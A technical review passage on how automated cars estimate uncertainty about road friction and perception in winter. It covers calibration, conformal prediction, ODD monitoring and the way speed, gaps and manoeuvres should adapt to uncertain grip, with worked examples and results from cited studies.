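They also damaged the images to test the OOD monitor. In the densest fog, it caught 28 of 29 errors per 100 images, but only by rejecting almost every image. With medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 6 of 39 errors, and adding the monitor of internal values raised this to 11. The four image properties apparently changed too little under this blur.

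### Monitoring the ODD itself

A car can also check directly whether it is still inside its ODD. The developer expresses the ODD as measurable limits on conditions such as visibility, rainfall or road temperature, and the car compares its current readings with those limits. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) rules out neural OOD detectors for this check because a learned detector would need its own safety argument and its own ODD.

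Another advantage of simple checks is that developers can estimate their effect. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences* gives the example of a system designed only for Germany. If half of all uses outside its scope happen abroad and the car detects 99 percent of those from its location, this check alone catches at least 49.5 percent of all uses outside the scope.

Choosing the limits is harder, especially when conditions interact. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that learns the limits from data, as readable rules for the conditions in which an object detector works reliably. The method then checks whether those conditions hold while the car drives.

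A car has no simple gauge for some conditions, such as faded lane markings or a damaged road surface. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether models that interpret both images and text could recognise such conditions without special training. They collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions and objects and asked four models to name what was there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 73 percent. On weather, the three strongest models found 69 to 77 percent.

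Ünal and colleagues consider this too low for a car to rely on, though good enough for checking a route in advance. They also warn that a false alarm can itself be dangerous if it makes the car stop unnecessarily in dense traffic. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their figures are probably out of date.

An ODD monitor catches only conditions that someone thought to list, so the objection about unknown hazards still stands. Ice is a known hazard, though, and a car can check for moisture and a freezing surface even if its training data contain no icy roads. For ice, such a check is more promising than a camera-based OOD detector, which is better suited to objects and scenes that nobody listed.

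The check can also respond before the car reaches a limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching ODD limit and restrict the car's driving before normal operation becomes unsafe. On the way to the bridge, a forecast of a damp deck at −1 °C could trigger a restriction while the camera still showed an ordinary wet road. However, the same forecast would also restrict the car on many salted bridges that had not frozen.

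## How far can the car's uncertainty estimates be trusted?

To treat a salted bridge differently from a frozen one, the car needs a probability of ice for each, such as the 16 percent calculated earlier for the frozen deck. Neural networks produce many of the numbers in this calculation, and the result is useful only if those numbers are roughly right in winter.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

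Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the observation. If a wet bridge deck and an icy one produce the same camera image, even a perfectly trained network could report only how often decks with that appearance are icy. More images of the same kind would not help it tell the two apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned. A network trained on few winter roads may estimate that frequency badly, and suitable training data would improve its estimate.

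Researchers often try to separate the two by comparing several networks. They measure the uncertainty in a probability p of ice by its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 50 percent and 0 at p = 0 or 100 percent. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average output. The aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. If four networks all output 50 percent, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If two output 0 percent and two output 100 percent, the total is also 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic, because each output has zero entropy and the outputs conflict.

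In practice the split is less clear. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something else about the scene can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though it is often called irreducible. On the bridge, measuring the road's temperature would do so.

Researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can contradict the entropy measure. If a fleet records only dry roads, and grip on dry roads gives no clue to grip on ice, the entropy measure classes the uncertainty about ice as epistemic, but another million dry kilometres would leave it unchanged. In Young's simplest example, a single observation from the missing condition removes the uncertainty completely. A fleet that rarely meets ice may also have no data on it. If one recording in 10,000 comes from ice, 5,000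 recordings have a 61 percent chance of including none.

The aleatoric and epistemic estimates also tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between them on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. A correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in the same order. *Position* (2026) cites three studies in which the aleatoric estimate was better at flagging unfamiliar images, although the epistemic estimate is the one meant to detect them. Comparing the two estimates is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a car needs a better sensor or more training data.

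### How networks produce an estimate

A **deep ensemble** is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting values. The spread of their predictions is the uncertainty estimate. If five networks predict friction values of 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.014. Five networks take about five times as much computing as one. They can also share a gap in their training data. If that data lacks black ice, for example, all five may predict about 0.7 on it, and the small spread would wrongly indicate low uncertainty.

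In their stop-sign tests, Vassilev and colleagues measured uncertainty by the spread in scores among five different detectors. They set any score below 0.20 to zero, so the spread is zero when all five detectors miss the sign. This is why their safety criterion also requires a high average score. Young shows that under one kind of training, the spread shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same, and that under another it mostly reflects the random starting values.

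**Dropout sampling** needs only one trained network. The software runs it several times on the same image, switching off a random set of its internal units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Developers can add this to an existing network if it contains dropout layers. However, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the uncertainty estimate is a coarse approximation and depends on the share of units switched off. On medical images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that dropout marked large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors.

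A network with a **learned variance** gives two outputs, a prediction μ and a variance σ². During training, each example with true value y adds this penalty:

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

(Here μ is the network's prediction, which may be a friction coefficient.) A large variance reduces the penalty for an error, but the logarithm adds a penalty that grows with the variance. For an error of a given size, the total penalty is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns how large its errors usually are on each kind of image. Predicting the variance takes almost no extra time. But training doesn't set the variance for kinds of image that are missing from the data, so the variance may be small on icy roads if the data didn't include them.

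**Evidential learning** is a single-pass method for labels. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each label, and the uncertainty is

u = C / (C + total evidence),

where C is the number of labels. With the labels dry, wet and snow, 27 units of evidence for "wet" give u = 3/30 = 0.1, and no evidence at all gives u = 1. An unfamiliar surface ought to produce little evidence, but a network can still find plenty of evidence for "wet" on black ice.

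### Calibrated overall, overconfident on snow

A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 95 percent of the labels it gives with 95 percent confidence should be right. Suppose a road-surface classifier produces 100,000 such labels, and only 1 percent are for snow-covered roads.

| Road | Labels at 95 percent confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
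| No snow | 99,000 | 94,400 | 95.4% |
| Snow | 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% |
| All roads | 100,000 | 95,000 | 95.0% |

Over all driving, the classifier is perfectly calibrated. On snow, it is wrong eight times as often as its confidence implies.

The expected calibration error, the usual summary figure, doesn't show this either. To calculate it, answers are grouped by similar confidence, and the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy are averaged, weighted by group size. Here the error is 0 for all roads together and 35 percentage points for snow alone.

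Calibration error also excludes objects that a detector misses, because they have no confidence score. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. For one of them, YOLO11m, average precision fell by 24 percent in snow and 54 percent at night. Its calibration error improved slightly at night, from 2.1 to 1.4 percentage points, even though it found only 5 of the 22 trucks in the night images. Another detector, DETR, was poorly calibrated even in clear weather, with an error of 44 percentage points, which rose to 58 at night.

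In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty when a network labels every pixel in a street scene. They trained on the clear images of Cityscapes and tested on versions with artificial rain and fog. Their ensemble saves time by sharing most of one network and repeating only the final part ten times. They also tested augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image and compares the outputs.

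| Method | Time per image | Calibration error, clear | Artificial rain | Artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 59 ms | 1.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Evidential learning | 73 ms | 5.0 | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| Augmentation | 203 ms | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Shared ensemble | 315 ms | 0.7 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 656 ms | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

The errors are in percentage points. The shared ensemble had excellent calibration in clear weather but was the second-worst method in rain. Augmentation was best in rain and second worst in fog. Dropout was the slowest, and a car at 50 km/h travels 9 m in the time it takes. The weather was artificial, so the exact ranking may differ on real roads, but the table gives no reason to expect a method that is well calibrated in one kind of weather to be well calibrated in another.

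### Testing the estimates on Finnish winter roads

Maanpää and colleagues compared their own grip estimator with four standard methods: an ensemble, dropout, a learned variance and quantile regression. Quantile regression predicts percentiles directly. For the 5th percentile, its training penalises overestimates 19 times as heavily as underestimates of the same size. The table shows how often the measured grip exceeded each method's 5th percentile, which should happen 95 percent of the time.

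| Method | Time per image | Familiar roads | Dark, snowing | Snowy, daylight | Wet and slushy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 74 ms | 90% | 82% | 92% | 75% |
| Dropout, ten samples | 18 ms | 90% | 80% | 87% | 68% |
| Learned variance | 15 ms | 97% | 97% | 93% | 83% |
| Quantile regression | 15 ms | 93% | 85% | 94% | 72% |
| Their own, by surface type | 32 ms | 97% | 89% | 100% | 98% |

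Even on familiar roads, the ensemble and dropout gave ranges that were too narrow, because their spread measures disagreement between predictions but not the noise in the grip values. The ensemble's range between the 5th and 95th percentiles was 0.04 wide on average, compared with 0.13 for the learned variance. On the slushy drive, measured grip was below the ensemble's cautious estimate, its 5th percentile, 25 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

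Dropout required much less computation here than in the tests by Landgraf and colleagues, probably because Maanpää and colleagues applied it only near the end of the network, so the computer could reuse most of the work. Learned variance, which also requires little computation, did better than the ensemble on all three unfamiliar drives, although researchers often treat ensembles as the standard for comparison. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) likewise found that deep ensembles did best on most measures for street scenes but not on calibration.

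Each unfamiliar drive was a single trip, so these percentages don't measure how often such failures occur over a winter. But they are consistent with benchmark studies from 2019 and 2023, which Maanpää and colleagues cite as evidence that many of these methods become overconfident when conditions change.

### A guarantee from past errors

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to a network's answers, based on how wrong the network was in the past. It works with any network, however poor its own uncertainty estimate. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, describe the common "split" version, which sets aside some data for this purpose. For friction, with a target of 95 percent, it works like this:

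1. Collect 999 calibration cases that played no part in training, each with a predicted and a measured friction value.
2. Give each case an error score, the predicted friction minus the measured friction. A high score means a dangerous overestimate.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 950th as the threshold. In general, with n cases and an accepted miss rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.
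4. While driving, subtract the threshold from each new prediction to get a lower bound on friction.

If the network predicts a friction of 0.70 and the threshold is 0.08, the lower bound is 0.62. The method guarantees at least a 95 percent probability that the true friction is at or above the bound. A less accurate network gets a larger threshold, so its bound is more cautious but equally reliable.

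The guarantee follows from counting. The new case and the 999 calibration cases together have 1,000 scores. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has at least a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the 950 smallest, and if it is, the bound holds. The condition that nothing distinguishes the cases, called exchangeability, means that shuffling all 1,000 would not change the probability of the data.

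A fixed margin is larger than necessary on easy scenes and can be too small on hard ones. Ries and colleagues therefore divided each error by the network's learned standard deviation, so that the margin grows with the network's estimate of its error. On CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, this raised the overlap between the widened boxes and the true outlines of objects from 45 to 51 percent. The share of objects fully inside their boxes fell from 72 to 69 percent but stayed above the guaranteed 60 percent. The detector had been trained on a different dataset, but the researchers apparently set the thresholds with data from CODA, so this did not test whether the guarantee holds in new conditions.

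### Why the guarantee fails on ice

Suppose all 999 calibration cases come from dry and wet roads. The car approaches the frozen deck, which looks wet, and the network predicts a friction of 0.70 with a lower bound of 0.62. The true friction is 0.1. The same would happen on every icy deck that looks wet, so the "95 percent" bound would never hold on these decks. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because the calibration cases included no ice.

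Adding ice to the calibration data in its natural proportion restores exchangeability over all driving, but the bound may still be unreliable on ice. A 95 percent guarantee allows the bound to fail on 50 of 1,000 bridge crossings. If 10 of those crossings are icy, the bound can fail on all 10 and still meet the guarantee.

A change in conditions can also make the margin too large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) set its thresholds in slow traffic, aiming for predictions that covered 90 percent of road users' true paths. In fast traffic, the same thresholds covered 99.8 percent, because fast vehicles move more predictably. Thresholds set in fast traffic would probably miss the target in slow traffic, so a developer can't assume that the error will be on the safe side.

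### Adjusting the threshold to the conditions

Researchers have developed several versions of conformal prediction for changing conditions. Each replaces the exchangeability assumption with something else the car or its developer must know.

| Version | How it works | What it needs | Difficulty on the frozen deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Cases that are more common in current conditions count for more | How common each kind of input is now and was in the calibration data | The camera image may be equally common on wet and icy decks |
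| Adaptive | Recent errors count for more, or each miss widens the margin | Prompt measurements of the true value | The surface changes suddenly, and gentle driving doesn't measure its friction |
| Condition-specific | Each condition has its own threshold | Enough cases from each condition, and a way to recognise it | The car must already know that the deck is icy |

For the weighted version, suppose roads below freezing make up 2 percent of the calibration cases but 40 percent of tonight's driving. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that the weight is the ratio of the two frequencies, so each case below freezing gets a weight of 0.40/0.02 = 20, and every other case gets 0.60/0.98, or about 0.6. This restores the guarantee only if the weights are right and the same inputs still lead to the same friction values. If the inputs include temperature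 but not salt, a change in the city's salting could break the second condition. If the calibration data contain no frozen roads, weighting can't help because there are no such cases to weight more heavily.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured what condition-specific thresholds cost. They used a related method, conformal risk control, to limit the average share of objects that a camera detector misses. It picks the highest confidence threshold for which

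(nR + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R is the average share missed in n calibration images and α is the permitted share, here 20 percent. With 100 images, R can be at most 19.2 percent.

On DAWN, the set of real bad-weather photographs that Aher also used, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses between 18.8 and 19.4 percent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On another dataset, BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects after dark. Night-time thresholds brought this back to 20 percent, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to act on.

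A miss budget of 20 percent is already very high for driving. The detector missed 11 to 18 percent of the objects even at its lowest confidence setting, so no threshold could have met a budget of 5 percent. It was a general-purpose detector with no winter training. A developer's own network should do better, but conformal methods still can't recover an object that the network never reports. Taylor and colleagues also had to supply the weather category themselves, because their camera-based estimates did not reliably identify fog.

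If the car can't reliably identify which condition it is in, it can use the most cautious threshold. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on changing mixtures of 26 kinds of data. The standard method missed its target on some mixtures. The most cautious threshold always met the target, but with far more margin than necessary. The paper's own methods adapted to the mixture and came closer to the target. However, all 26 kinds were in the calibration data, so the result doesn't extend to conditions that nobody recorded.

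### Which uses the estimates can bear

The evidence is strongest for using uncertainty to rank answers. Landgraf and colleagues counted a pixel as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for its image, so random estimates would flag about 50 percent of the wrong pixels. The shared ensemble flagged 92 percent of them in clear images, 89 percent in fog and 83 percent in artificial rain, even though its calibration was ten times worse in rain. That is good enough for choosing which winter recordings people should label, or which part of an image the car should check with another sensor. But because half the pixels in every image count as uncertain, this test can't show whether the network's uncertainty rises when a whole image is unreliable.

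Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network to predict the next turn on a race track marked out with cones. The network can assign belief to sets of answers, such as "medium or hard left". Its uncertainty was clearly higher on 268 images of fallen, random or confusing cones than on ordinary images. Black ice often doesn't look ambiguous as those scenes did, so the network's uncertainty may not rise in the same way.

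It is reasonable for the car to be cautious when its estimated uncertainty is high, even if the exact number is wrong. A low estimate is evidence of safety only in conditions where the developer has checked the estimates separately. If tests on salted wet roads support a stated 5 percent risk, a planner can use it as a real probability on those roads, but the tests do not justify the same figure on ice.

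Even with separate tests, the estimates can't support claims about very rare failures. For a miss rate of α, conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases before it can set any threshold. It needs 19 cases for a miss rate of 5 percent, 999 for one in a thousand, and 999,999 for one in a million. For a guarantee on ice, all the cases would have to come from icy roads. Successive images from one bridge on one morning are nearly identical, so a million of them would fall far short of the requirement.

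## How should uncertainty change speed, distance and manoeuvres?

A friction estimate or a warning about a dirty lidar makes a car safer only if it changes how the car drives. The planner can slow the car, leave a longer gap, or steer and brake more gently.

### Speed and detection range

A car should be able to stop within its reliable detection range d, the distance within which it detects a relevant obstacle with the required probability. At speed v and with a response time t, this means

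vt + v²/(2μg) ≤ d.

Solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v = μg · [√(t² + 2d/(μg)) − t].

Suppose snow and dirt cut a sensor's range to 40 m, and the car takes half a second to respond. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.3, the car can drive at about 50 km/h and still stop within that range, travelling 7 m before it brakes and 33 m while braking. If μ is 0.1, it can drive at only about 30 km/h. The table gives the permitted speed for other ranges.

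| Detection range | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 51 km/h | 34 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 40 m | 77 km/h | 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 80 m | 114 km/h | 73 km/h | 43 km/h |

The rule uses the μ of the road where the car would brake, such as a bridge ahead, and assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If two cars meet on a single-track road, each has only about half the distance between them in which to stop.

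As with braking distance, it is dangerous to base speed on the mean of an uncertain μ. On the bridge deck with a 16 percent chance of ice, the mean is 0.60, which would allow a car with a range of 40 m to drive at 68 km/h. If the deck is icy, braking slows the car only to 63 km/h before it hits a van at the edge of that range.

### Following another car on ice

Behind a moving car, the gap can be shorter than the full stopping distance, because the car ahead also needs some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated a safe gap for Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes at up to a_f. The car behind accelerates at up to a_acc during its response time t, then brakes at a_r or harder. The smallest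 safe gap is

v_r t + ½a_acc t² + (v_r + a_acc t)²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f that of the car ahead. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car behind has to respond and brake as assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it then never hits the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than a_f.

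The car can check this condition from current speeds and distances, without predicting the traffic. But as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out, nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about other vehicles. On ice, the most important assumption is about their grip. The next table applies the formula to two cars at 50 km/h, with a half-second response time and no acceleration.

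| μ for the car ahead | μ for the car behind | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 7 m |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 86 m |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 93 m |

A self-driving car would follow much too closely if it assumed that both cars would slide equally far. A gap of 7 m is enough if they are on the same ice, but the car ahead may have studded tyres or may already have reached a salted stretch, so it could stop in a shorter distance. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that brakes in a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

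They also calculated gaps for two cars at 90 km/h, where the car ahead can brake at up to 1 g. The gap is 695 m if the car behind might brake at only 0.05 g, and 41 m if it can brake at 0.6 g or more. The larger figure is somewhat inflated because the calculation assumes that the car behind could accelerate at 0.3 g during its response time, which is impossible on such slippery ice. Without that acceleration, the gap is still 618 m.

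Koopman and colleagues also found an error in the opposite case, when the car behind has better grip. The original proof assumes that the car behind brakes less hard than the one ahead, so that the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped. Suppose a car with μ = 0.8 is doing 80 km/h behind one doing 50 km/h with its wheels on an icy strip where μ = 0.1. The original formula gives a safe gap of zero because the faster car needs less distance to stop, but that car would hit the other while both were still braking unless it started at least 10 m behind. The corrected formula also accounts for the gap at the moment when both cars have the same speed.

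### Why a swerve may not be available

The friction circle, which limits braking and steering together, can be written as a formula. If a_x is the braking deceleration and a_y the sideways acceleration, then

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg.

A car travelling at speed v round a bend of radius R needs a lateral acceleration of v²/R. At 50 km/h on a bend with a radius of 100 m, this is 1.93 m/s². If μ is 0.2, the tyres can provide 1.96 m/s² for cornering and braking combined (as a vector sum), which leaves 0.36 m/s² for braking. At 40 km/h, 1.5 m/s² remains. A car that checks only whether it can get round the bend may therefore be unable to stop for an obstacle in it. *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning at the Limits of Handling* (2020) describes a worse case, in which a car entering a curve at 54 km/h handles it comfortably on a dry road but slides into the opposing lane on a wet one. The paper's planner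 updates the limits on tyre force as the friction estimate changes.

Swerving can look attractive on ice. If a car spends all its grip on moving sideways by a distance w and straightening up again, it travels

2v√(w/(μg))

in the meantime, treating the car as a point. This distance grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with its square. For a 3 m sideways move, swerving takes less distance than braking above about 70 km/h if μ is 0.8, but already above about 25 km/h if μ is 0.1.

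A planner that chose the manoeuvre needing less distance would thus often swerve on ice, where swerving is least dependable. The next lane may be occupied, or it may be more slippery because fewer cars have used it. Swerving also requires an accurate estimate of μ. If the planner assumes 0.2 when the true value is 0.1, the car starts to swerve 34 m before the van instead of 49 m, and moves at most 1.5 m sideways by the time it reaches the van. Slowing down early is safer because it shortens the stopping distance whatever the value of μ.

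### Choosing a speed when μ is uncertain

One way to allow for uncertainty is a chance constraint, which requires the car to respect a limit with at least a chosen probability. For stopping, it is

P(stopping distance ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the accepted chance of failure. Calculating this exactly can be slow, so planners often keep only a mean and a standard deviation and leave a margin of ν standard deviations. Vaskov, Quirynen and colleagues (2023), in *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, give two choices of ν. For ε = 5 percent, a bell curve gives ν = 1.64. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution but gives √((1 − ε)/ε) = 4.36.

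In worst-case planning, the developer sets a range of possible friction values without assigning them probabilities, and the car has to be safe for all of them.

The table shows the results of these methods for the uncertain bridge deck, again with a range of 40 m and a response time of half a second. The standard deviation of μ is 0.22, and the worst case assumes μ could be as low as 0.05.

| Method | μ used | Permitted speed | What has to be true |
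|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 68 km/h | Overestimating grip does no more harm than underestimating it |
| Chance constraint, bell curve | 0.24 | 46 km/h | Friction follows a bell curve with this mean and spread |
| Chance constraint, both surfaces | 0.10 | 30 km/h | The chance of ice and the friction on it are right |
| Chance constraint, Cantelli | Below 0 | Car cannot drive | The mean and spread are right |
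| Worst case | 0.05 | 22 km/h | Friction is never below 0.05 |

A bell curve doesn't fit here because friction has two likely values, 0.7 and 0.1, and most of the curve lies between them. Cantelli's inequality still holds in that case, but its bound is too cautious to be useful. Worst-case planning would limit the car to 22 km/h on every wet road unless the car had good evidence that there was no ice.

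The chance constraint with both surfaces gives a sensible speed here but, like the 5th percentile, does not account for ice when its probability is below 5 percent. At 4 percent, it would permit 73 km/h. Conditional value at risk avoids this jump in speed by averaging over the worst outcomes. If the average stopping distance in the worst 5 percent of cases has to be at most 40 m, a 4 percent chance of ice limits the car to 33 km/h, because four-fifths of those cases are icy. A 1 percent chance limits it to 52 km/h. The car still needs a realistic probability of ice, but a small error no longer doubles its speed.

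These probabilities are for failing to stop in time, not for crashing, since the bridge deck is usually clear. A developer could therefore accept a higher ε, but treating ice and obstacles as independent would be wrong, because a car that has just crashed is more likely to be on an icy bridge than on a dry one.

The car also has to allow for errors in d. If there is a 5 percent chance that μ is lower than assumed and a 5 percent chance that the car detects the obstacle too late, the chance that at least one of these happens can be as high as 10 percent.

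### Testing a chance constraint on snow

Vaskov and colleagues tested chance constraints with model predictive control, in which the software plans a short stretch of driving, carries out the first step, then plans again. Their controller planned two seconds ahead, 20 times a second. It used ordinary car sensors to estimate how the tyres responded, and used the uncertainty of that estimate to set its margins.

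In simulation, the car made nine double lane changes, the middle three on snow and the rest on dry asphalt. The researchers ran this 200 times at each of two speeds, varying the friction on snow by up to 20 percent. At 68 km/h, both the controller with chance constraints and a version that used only the mean estimate stayed within the lateral limits. At 79 km/h, the mean-only version lost control in some runs, while the controller with chance constraints never crossed the limits.

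A controller that always assumed asphalt friction lost control after reaching the snow in every simulation. One that always assumed snow friction did much better but still crossed the limits at times, so assuming low grip everywhere isn't automatically safe. Another version used only a mean friction estimate but stayed stable, because its simpler estimator underestimated grip in hard manoeuvres and so accidentally added a safety margin.

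The experiment had no ice or obstacles, and the estimator took about a second to adapt to the new surface. The limits were also soft, so when the controller found no plan that met them all, it could exceed them at a penalty instead of having no plan. The 95 percent target is therefore not a guarantee.

More recent methods try to protect the planner from bad estimates. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) adds a monitor that stops the controller from learning when its data don't fit the model. This method too has been tested only in simulation, and its planner looks for the fastest feasible path, which leaves little margin for overestimating grip. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses conformal prediction to tighten the planner's limits.

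### Planning with several models

A planner can also use disagreement between neural networks. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early version called robust imitative planning, which uses several networks trained on recordings of expert driving. Each network scores a plan by the logarithm of the likelihood that an expert would drive that way, so scores closer to zero are better.

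Suppose three networks score two plans, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −1 | −1 | −8 | −3.3 | −8 |
| Slow down | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 |

Averaging the networks' scores favours keeping speed, because two networks score it much higher than slowing down. The worst-case version compares the lowest score for each action, and so slows the car down. Averaging assumes that the networks' errors partly cancel out. The worst-case version needs only one network to detect the danger, but it also lets a single badly trained network override the others.

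Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested them on kinds of road that the town lacked. The table shows the percentage of trips completed without a crash or traffic violation.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Average of several | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| Worst case of several | 87 | 88 | 42 |

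Both versions helped, but even the better one failed on most roundabout trips. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that using uncertainty in planning is not always enough, and suggest handing over to a human driver or switching to a safe fallback, though a driverless car can only do the latter. Black ice remains a problem for this ensemble, as for others, because networks trained without examples of it may all favour maintaining speed.

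### Limits that adapt to the weather

Yang and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a "context-adaptive safety envelope", a set of limits on steering, braking and acceleration that changes with the conditions. Every two seconds, their image model labels the road surface, weather and light. A table converts the surface label into a friction value of 0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet or 0.2 for snow. The weather and light labels determine the observability score o, from 0 to 1.

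The envelope limits braking and steering together, and keeps enough grip in reserve for the car to stay in its lane. It also uses the RSS gap with the current friction value and adds a visibility margin of

(d₀ + τv) · (1 − o)^α,

where d₀, τ and α are constants. The margin disappears in perfect visibility and grows with speed when visibility is poor. A predictive controller then chooses the steering and acceleration within these limits.

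They compared it in CARLA with three other controllers. The basic one had no envelope, and the fixed one always assumed a dry road in clear weather. The third, from earlier research, used a similar image model to choose speeds and gaps but had no model of tyre friction. In the hardest test, the car ahead braked sharply to a stop. Each controller made 18 runs in each condition, at 40 to 90 km/h. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

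| Condition | Basic | Earlier image model | Fixed envelope | Adaptive envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, clear day | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wet, heavy rain at night | 50 | 78 | 94 | 100 |
| Snow, clear night | 6 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The fixed envelope usually kept a large enough gap on snow, but it braked and steered too hard for the surface, so the car slid out of its lane. On snow with no car ahead, the adaptive controller completed all 18 runs by slowing before bends, while the basic and fixed controllers completed six each.

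Yang and colleagues also tested the two adaptations separately. Adapting only to friction raised success on snow from 50 to 100 percent, which is strong evidence that this adaptation matters. The evidence for adapting to visibility is weaker, because it raised success in the rain from 94 to 100 percent, a difference of only one run in 18. Adapting to visibility also produced larger gaps, which allowed gentler braking and left more grip for steering.

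The main limitation is that the controller nearly always had the right friction value. The researchers had matched the table to the simulator's friction, and their image model labelled the road surface correctly in 99.4 percent of test images from the same simulator. The experiment therefore shows how much correct information helps but doesn't show what happens when the label is wrong. If the model labelled black ice "wet", as in the earlier example, the envelope would permit four times the available braking force. Labels also arrive late. With two seconds between images and 1.2 seconds to process each one, a car at 50 km/h can travel about 44 m before its limits adjust to a change in the scene.

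### Training a car to stay in its lane on snow

Another approach is to train the controller to cope with disturbances without estimating friction. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie, 2025) uses reinforcement learning and adds an adversary, a second network trained to make the car drive badly. The command sent to the simulated car was 90 percent the controller's and 10 percent the adversary's, so the controller learned to keep the car in its lane despite the interference.

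One study compared two new controllers with a standard one and an existing one trained against an adversary. Training took place in the CARLA simulator with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.6, artificial snowflakes and missing lane markings, and testing used 50 random routes with μ = 0.5. One new controller removes snowflakes from the image, estimates the centre of the lane and keeps a memory of earlier measurements. The other works directly from the image and learns which parts of it to focus on.

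| Controller | Typical distance from lane centre | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.42 m | 0.22 m |
| Existing, with adversary | 0.34 m | 0.17 m |
| New, with memory | 0.27 m | 0.14 m |
| New, directly from the image | 0.23 m | 0.11 m |

(The typical distance is the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight.)

The new controllers clearly steered more accurately, but they were tested on a surface with much more grip than ice. Aghdasian and colleagues describe a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.5 as similar to icy or snow-packed roads, but Navin and colleagues measured 0.35 on packed snow and 0.09 on ice. A 10 percent disturbance is also small compared with a bend that needs twice the available grip. Aghdasian and colleagues report average errors but not how often the car left its lane or crashed, and they leave moving traffic to future work.

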